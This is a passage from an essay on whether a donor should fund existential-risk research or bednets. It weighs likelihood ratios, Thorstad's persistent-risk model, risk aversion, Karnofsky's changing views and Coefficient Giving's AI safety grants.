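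| Base rate | After a ratio of 3 | After a ratio of 10 | After a ratio of 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 1% | 3% | 9% | 50% |
| 25% | 50% | 77% | 97% |

Two donors could agree completely about the quality of an argument, both giving it a likelihood ratio of 10, and still disagree about extinction. A donor who started from the species rate would think extinction very unlikely, while one who started from the technology rate would think it probable.

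A ratio of 99 is hard to reach. Even if every true claim had a persuasive argument, it would require that at most about one in 99 false claims of the same kind had an equally persuasive one. Clever people argue well for false claims much more often than that, as Beckstead's imaginary creationist does. People also search for arguments and repeat the best ones. Suppose each person who defends a certain false claim has a 3% chance of producing a persuasive argument. If one person tries, the ratio for a persuasive argument could be as high as 33. If 20 people try independently and readers see only the best attempt, that attempt has a 46% chance of being persuasive, and the ratio can be no higher than about 2.

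Some evidence is this strong. In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, Hanson said that the survival of the stars was weak evidence that aliens do not eat them. A reader replied that if star-eating aliens lived within radio range, people would almost certainly have noticed stars disappearing. The reader put the chance of seeing no disappearances at 1% if the aliens existed and 99% if they didn't, which is a ratio of 99. The evidence is strong because it would be very unlikely if the aliens existed. A persuasive essay is seldom such strong evidence, because people can usually write one even for a false claim.

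Mathematical proofs are the main exception, because readers can check every step and software can do so mechanically. Software is so unlikely to accept a proof of a false theorem that a machine-checked proof can outweigh almost any base rate. Only 127 of OpenAI's 372 results came with such a check. Mowshowitz notes in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the company soon withdrew three of its manuscripts, none of which had been machine-checked. Nobody can check an argument about the next fifty years this way, and a mistake in it can go unnoticed for decades.

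Nobody has measured how often people make persuasive arguments for false claims about the future. That would require a collection of arguments that well-informed readers found persuasive before the outcome was known, including arguments since forgotten. Without that measurement, a likelihood ratio between 2 and 10 seems a reasonable guess for a long argument whose main steps nobody has tested. Two such arguments could together reach a ratio of 100, but only if each had a ratio of 10 and they did not share a doubtful premise.

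However, the argument for the donor's grant does not have to show that extinction is likely. It only has to raise the odds tenfold to get from the species rate of 0.01% to the 0.1% that Greaves and MacAskill use, and anyone who starts from 1% is already above that. So the donor can accept that verbal arguments are weak evidence and still take the risk seriously. There is much less support for the claim that $1 billion would remove a hundredth of the risk, because it has no track record and hardly any argument behind it.

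## What this means for funding existential-risk research

Suppose someone estimates that a $1 million research grant would cut the chance of human extinction by one in ten million. With 8 billion people alive, the grant would save 800 lives in expectation, at $1,250 each, making it about three times as cost-effective as bednets. If the donor thinks the estimate is ten times too high, the cost rises to $12,500 a life, and bednets are about three times as cost-effective as the research. If the donor also counts future generations, the research is again more cost-effective, by a factor of thousands.

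| Use of $1 million | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| Research, estimate as given, people alive now | 800 | $1,250 |
| Research, after a tenfold discount, people alive now | 80 | $12,500 |
| Research, after the discount, with 100 trillion future people | 1 million | $1 |
| Bednets | 240 | $4,100 |

The discounted grant is the one the donor has been considering all along, since Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figures imply a cut of one in 100 million for $1 million. (The lives are not quite alike. A child saved from malaria might gain 60 years, while Bostrom's average victim of extinction would lose about 40, so in years of life the undiscounted research leads by only about two to one.)

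If we count only people alive now, $1 million of research must lower the risk by one in 33 million to match the nets. Whether it does depends on how large the risk is and what share of it money can remove. If the risk is 0.1%, $1 billion would have to remove 3% of it. At the superforecasters' 0.38% it would have to remove 0.8%, and at the experts' 3% only 0.1%. People have made careful forecasts of the risk, but nobody has measured the share that money would remove, so we don't know whether the research matches the nets.

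A donor can check an estimate of how much a grant reduces existential risk by scaling it up. If the total risk is 0.1% and each $1 million lowers the probability of catastrophe by one in ten million, then $10 billion would remove all of the risk. That is hard to believe, so the donor has to think that the total risk is larger, that later grants would achieve much less, or that the estimate is too high.

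Greaves and MacAskill would count future people, which makes the exact share almost irrelevant. The forum essay *A Case Against Strong Longtermism* calculates that, on their main estimate of 10²⁴ future people, spending the entire GDP of the United States to cut the risk by 0.0000000000005% would be as cost-effective as GiveWell's top charities. The essay supports reducing existential risk but opposes funding highly speculative projects on the basis of such calculations.

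Suppose a donor pulls the original estimate toward a prior, using the same spreads as before and counting only living people. That donor should fund the research if the typical research grant does at least a twentieth as much good as bednets. A cluster thinker would give little weight to a threefold lead that rests on a guess, and would look harder at the researchers' record and other experts' opinions of the plan. Narayanan and Kapoor would discard the one-in-ten-million figure and judge the research on other grounds. The donor still has to guess an unmeasured quantity, and the choice of method mostly determines which one.

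### When the danger never passes

The table's estimate of a million lives is based on the assumption that humanity will last a million years if it survives this century. The philosopher David Thorstad has pointed out that this is hard to reconcile with the belief that extinction is a serious risk. If the risk is high now and stays high, humanity will probably not last long whatever anyone does this century, so preventing extinction now would save fewer future lives.

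In his simplest model, every century of human life has the same value v, and every century carries the same risk r of extinction. A project lowers this century's risk by an amount d. Its expected benefit is

d × (v + v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + …) = dv/r.

With ten billion people a century, the grant is worth the following.

| Risk in every century | Lives saved if the grant cuts the risk by 1 in 10 million | After the tenfold discount |
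|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10 million | 1 million |
| 1% | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 20% | 5,000 | 500 |

The top row matches Greaves and MacAskill's smallest population estimate, because a risk of 0.01% a century gives humanity about a million years. At 20%, the discounted grant is only about twice as good as nets.

If a project instead removes a fixed share f of this century's risk, then d equals fr, so r cancels and the benefit is fv. Someone who puts the risk at 20% and someone who puts it at 0.2% should therefore value removing 1% of it equally, at 100 million lives. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth no more than one century of human life, which is enormous but not astronomical.

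Supporters of existential-risk work commonly reply that the present is only a "time of perils", after which the risk will fall to almost nothing, perhaps because safe AI will guard against the remaining dangers or because people will have settled other planets. If the risk falls to 0.01% a century, the discounted grant is worth about a million lives again. Rethink Priorities found reasons to be unsure of the assumptions behind this hypothesis, and found that existential-risk work has astronomical value only under a few assumptions.

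The reply matters even to a donor who is not confident in it. If there is a 1% chance that the danger will pass, and the risk otherwise stays at 10% permanently, the discounted grant has an expected value of about 11,000 lives. Nearly all of that value comes from the 1% chance. Thorstad's argument therefore does little to persuade a donor who follows expected value even when it depends on a small chance, but it matters much more to one who wanted a case for the research that did not rely on an unlikely and very large payoff.

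### Aversion to risk

Many people are reluctant to follow expected value when it favours a long shot over a sure thing. Rethink Priorities built a cross-cause cost-effectiveness model that lets users enter a range for each uncertain quantity and see the resulting range of values for different kinds of project. In related work, the organisation compared global health, animal welfare and existential risk under three types of risk aversion, which change the ranking in different directions. The undiscounted grant of 800 lives can illustrate this.

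Some people are averse to bad outcomes for the world. One way to model this is to square the probability of avoiding the worst outcome, so that a 50% chance of avoiding it counts as only 25%. If humanity has a 99.9% chance of surviving, raising that chance by one in ten million raises its square by about two in ten million, so the grant is worth about 1,600 lives instead of 800. This attitude favours work against extinction but counts against long shots at a wonderful future.

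Other people are averse to making no difference. They apply the same squaring to the chance that their own money matters, so one in ten million becomes one in 100 trillion, and the grant is worth less than a ten-thousandth of a life. Bednets are almost certain to do some good, so the squaring barely reduces their value. Rethink Priorities thinks this attitude is common, but it is hard to defend from the point of view of the people in danger, who have no reason to care which donor's money saves them.

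The third kind is aversion to probabilities that rest on little evidence. If the true reduction in risk could be anywhere from one in a million to one in a billion, a donor who judges by the bottom of the range counts only eight expected lives saved and funds bed nets instead.

Rethink Priorities also ran an analysis that counted only the benefits to the next few generations. It found that, on plausible assumptions, work on existential risk is likely to be at most ten times as cost-effective as global health work, and competitive with work on animals. The grant's threefold lead over bednets is consistent with this. It doesn't take much risk aversion of the second or third kind to eliminate a lead of that size.

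### How Karnofsky changed his mind

In 2012, Karnofsky explained on LessWrong why GiveWell would not recommend the Singularity Institute, the charity now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute hoped to work out how to give a superintelligent AI goals that humans would approve of. Karnofsky thought that even if 100 brilliant people had checked its design, switching the AI on would carry a more than 90% chance of disaster, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way.

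He also thought the institute had overlooked a safer option. An advanced AI might be a "tool" that gives advice instead of an "agent" that acts. Google Maps, for example, displays the best route but does not drive the car. He thought the institute might even be raising the risk by encouraging people to think about agents. Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director, generally agreed that the complaints were either correct or not yet clearly answered by the institute.

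Karnofsky rejected the argument that even a minuscule chance that the institute was right was enough reason to fund it, and he noted that its leading figures also rejected this argument. He still thought existential risk was a fairly promising area for philanthropy.

Karnofsky's *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016) announced a large shift in his views, and a longer Open Philanthropy document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*, gives the reasons. The most important reason concerned experts' lack of interest in AI risk, which in 2012 he had taken as a sign that they knew of strong objections and were not bothering to explain them. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked on AI, and they told him that their colleagues had mostly not thought about the risks.

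Karnofsky then expected AI researchers to ignore or pan Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which made much the same case as the institute. Instead, it drew a good deal of praise, and Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, agreed there was a problem. Karnofsky found the published criticisms weak, and he saw no researcher use his distinction between tools and agents. A conference in early 2015 convinced him that the hidden objections did not exist. He concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise.

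This was a fair test of his old view, which implied a prediction that turned out to be wrong. But the failed prediction only removed a reason for dismissing the danger, and a book's reception is very little evidence of what $1 million of research would achieve.

He also changed his views on evidence. He had believed that people rarely do much good without trying something, seeing how it goes and adjusting. Reading about 100 claimed successes of philanthropy weakened this belief, because many had come about without much feedback and had turned out roughly as the funders intended. He was also impressed by how well thinkers such as Jeremy Bentham had done with simple logic and few facts. He knew that such examples might reflect survivorship bias, but he doubted that this fully explained them.

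Karnofsky changed his view only partly. He still thought it unwise to bet on an idea just because it seemed logical and had no obvious flaw. He considered it highly defensible for people with little time to investigate to stay with GiveWell's top charities.

### Hits and worldviews

By then Karnofsky was running Open Philanthropy, which adopted an approach he called "hits-based giving". Open Philanthropy was willing to fund work more than 90% likely to fail if the expected value was high enough, hoping that a few enormous successes would make up for many failures. One of its examples was the Rockefeller Foundation's crop research, which started the Green Revolution and might have made up for many failures. Another was Katharine McCormick's funding of early research on the contraceptive pill.

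A funder looking for such hits has to set aside some ordinary safeguards. Open Philanthropy said it would not insist on strong evidence, defer to experts, or expect to justify every grant fully in writing. It also said it would not put extreme weight on avoiding conflicts of interest and intellectual bubbles, since its best advisers might be friends of its staff. But it promised to disclose such connections to decision makers and to seek out opposing views.

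These rules make sense if great opportunities usually look bad to outsiders. But worthless projects look bad to them too, so the funder needs some other way to tell the two apart, and a run of failures will not quickly show which kind it has been funding. The forum post *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* proposed a study of how often such grants succeed and offered $1,500 to whoever carried it out. The problem is worse for extinction research, because nobody would know if a grant had succeeded.

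Open Philanthropy spread its money across several worldviews rather than putting it all into its best guess. A worldview here is a set of debatable beliefs about facts, morals and method that favours one kind of giving. Karnofsky argued in *Worldview Diversification* (2016) that a large funder should put substantial money behind each worldview it finds plausible. His main practical reason was diminishing returns. He guessed that giving ten times as much to a cause such as AI risk might do only twice as much good.

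Suppose a funder splits its budget equally among ten worldviews, and each tenth does 5 units of good under the favourite and 1 unit under each of the others. Splitting the money produces 5 + 9 = 14 units, while giving it all to the favourite only doubles 5 units to 10. Splitting loses this advantage if the favourite does more than nine times as much good as each of the others. A funder who accepted the ratio of 4,000 to one between research and bednets would therefore have no reason to buy bednets for the sake of spreading the money. Karnofsky did not accept such ratios. After allowing for doubts about the calculations themselves, he thought the plausible worldviews were roughly comparable, and he described this as something like cluster thinking.

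He also asked what people with different values would agree to if none of them knew who would end up rich. They might promise that whoever became rich would fund everyone's best opportunities. With returns diminishing this fast, the rich person's own cause would lose at most about half of what it could have had, and the others would gain far more. Working on several causes also keeps experienced staff available in case the funder changes its mind.

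Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification*, the current statement of the policy, relies more on moral philosophy. It describes four worldviews, centred on global health, catastrophic risk, scientific progress and animals, and argues that there may be no common scale for comparing them. Coefficient Giving admits it has no precise formula for dividing the money. It also thinks smaller donors can reasonably concentrate on one area, so the policy gives the donor with $1 million little help in choosing which area to fund.

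### Where the money goes now

Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the organization directed over $1 billion in 2025. Its giving to technical AI safety, which excludes its work on AI policy and pandemics, rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million, spread over more than 200 grants. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, writes that he was at first sceptical of the AI work, and that people who expected rapid progress have since made much more accurate predictions than he did. He adds that giving also increased because more capable AI systems had made useful safety experiments easier to do, and the field was now limited by money and talent.

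Global health has still received the largest share of the money from Coefficient Giving's main donors, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*. In 2026 Coefficient raised its commitment to GiveWell's recommendations for the year from $175 million to $1 billion, which it calls a one-off surge. GiveWell's grants in 2025 totaled $418 million, according to its *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026).

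In Berger's letter, Coefficient also credits its global health grants with saving over 100,000 lives. For AI safety, it cites the growth of the field. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a training programme whose first cohort had five fellows. MATS now runs several cohorts a year, each of around 100 people, and reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. This is a success at building a field, but it is the funder's own account, and nobody can convert the number of researchers into a reduction in extinction risk.

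*AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports Berger's projection that wealth from AI will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. Anthropic had done so by late November. Only some of the money will go to safety, but that could still transform the field. If Karnofsky's guess about diminishing returns is right and returns fall smoothly, a tenfold increase in funding leaves each further dollar doing a fifth as much good. That alone would turn the research grant's three-to-one lead over bednets into a narrow loss. But the guess is ten years old, and Berger's remark about shortages suggests that returns may have held up better.

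The new money also depends on the success of the companies whose products the researchers study. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value within two years, and how badly this would hurt safety funding. One commenter answered that it might not matter much, because funding would be worth far less then. Bednet funding is also partly exposed to this risk. The Against Malaria Foundation announced in *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) that some of the proceeds from those investments will pay for nets.

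### Paying for evidence

Unlike most other speculative spending, research can produce evidence about whether to fund more of it. While a funder who stocks a shelter against nuclear war will probably never learn whether it was a good idea, one who pays for a safety experiment may find out in a year that the method doesn't work and can spend the rest of the money elsewhere.

A funder with $100 million might think a research method has a 10% chance of working. If it works, each $1 million spent on it cuts the risk of extinction by one in a million, saving 8,000 lives in expectation. If it doesn't, the money does nothing. The average is 800 lives per $1 million, as in the original estimate. A more sceptical funder who gives the method a 1% chance would get an average of 80 lives, as in the discounted estimate. A $1 million study would show whether the method works and leave $99 million for whichever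 option proved better.

| Chance that the method works | Expected lives without the study | Expected lives with the study | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80,000 (fund the research) | 100,600 | 20,600 |
| 1% | 24,000 (buy nets) | 31,400 | 7,400 |

The two funders disagree by a factor of ten and would spend their money on different things without the study, but both should pay for it. The hopeful funder gains because a bad result would lead it to spend its money on nets instead, and the sceptical one gains because a good result would reveal a much better option. This may be the best argument for funding some research while the main estimate is still a guess.

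The gain from the study depends on how much funding its result will guide. With these figures, the study is worth its cost only if it guides at least about $5 million. A donor with $1 million could not justify the study for their own giving alone, but could publish the result for larger funders to use.

Most studies will not settle the question. If this one gave the right answer only 60% of the time, a bad result would lower the hopeful funder's estimate from 10% to about 7%, and a good one would raise the sceptic's from 1% to 1.5%. The research beats nets whenever the method has more than a 3% chance of working, so neither funder would change their decision and the study would waste $1 million. To change the hopeful funder's decision, it would have to be right nearly 80% of the time, and to change the sceptic's, about 75%. An experiment can establish fairly reliably whether a training method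 stops today's AI systems from misbehaving in a new test. But the funders need to know whether the method would restrain a much more capable system, and it is doubtful that any present experiment could answer that with 80% accuracy.

Research can also make things worse. A study of how pandemics might start could teach someone to start one, and a safety technique could make AI systems more useful and speed up the race to build them. In the example, the hopeful funder's gain of 20,600 lives is cancelled out if doing the study raises the chance of extinction by about one in 390,000. Nobody can measure an increase that small, so a funder has to judge in advance which findings would be dangerous to publish or to discover at all.

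A donor who counts future generations needs studies that compare one line of existential-risk research with another, or that show whether a project reduces the risk or adds to it. Studies that compare the research with bednets are of little use to this donor, because the research has the higher expected value at almost any probability of success.

### Rules for giving under uncertainty

A large funder can decide in advance what share of its money each worldview will get. Open Philanthropy planned to do this with separate "buckets" of capital, so that it would not commit its whole budget on the basis of one estimate, however large. The shares are a matter of judgement, and a funder that optimizes each bucket separately can miss projects that do fairly well under several worldviews. Suppose bednets score 100 for people who care about the present and 0 for people who care about the far future,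 AI research scores the reverse, and a third project scores 80 for both groups. Splitting the money evenly between bednets and AI research would score 50 for each group, while funding the third project would score 80.

This is a reason to look for work that is useful under several views. Better respirators and systems that detect new diseases could reduce the risk of extinction, and they would also save lives in an ordinary pandemic. Coefficient Giving says it favours AI work that seems good across many futures. Choosing projects this way makes a donor less dependent on any one estimate, but the rule is easy to abuse because people can claim a second benefit for nearly any project. The donor should ask for a separate estimate of the ordinary benefit, in deaths prevented per dollar, and compare it with that of bed nets. If it is a hundredth of what nets achieve, the case for funding the project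 depends mainly on its chance of preventing extinction.

Paying in stages helps when failures show early. For the $1 million grant with a 10% chance of success, the donor might release $100,000 first and the rest only if the early work went well. If the first stage exposed half of the failures and never stopped a project that would have worked, the average cost would fall to $595,000 for the same 800 lives, or about $740 each. With a 1% chance of success, it would fall only to about $6,900 a life, which is still more than nets cost. Stages also require a milestone tied to the danger, since researchers can publish papers and hire staff on schedule without making anyone safer. A funder may have to spend some money before it knows what to ask for, because Open Philanthropy found that good opportunities often appear only after a funder has shown interest in a cause.

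Staff at Coefficient Giving already record forecasts of whether grantees will reach their milestones. To be useful here, the forecasts would also have to cover results that matter for safety, such as whether a leading AI company will adopt a method within two years, both with and without the grant. Forecasts of what would happen without the grant can never be scored, but an independent panel could at least judge them. Coefficient made about 200 technical AI safety grants in 2025, averaging less than $800,000, close to the size of the donor's. If a tenth of them became hits by a standard fixed beforehand, there would be about 20 hits, and if one in fifty did, there would be about four. A funder could tell those two rates apart within a few years.
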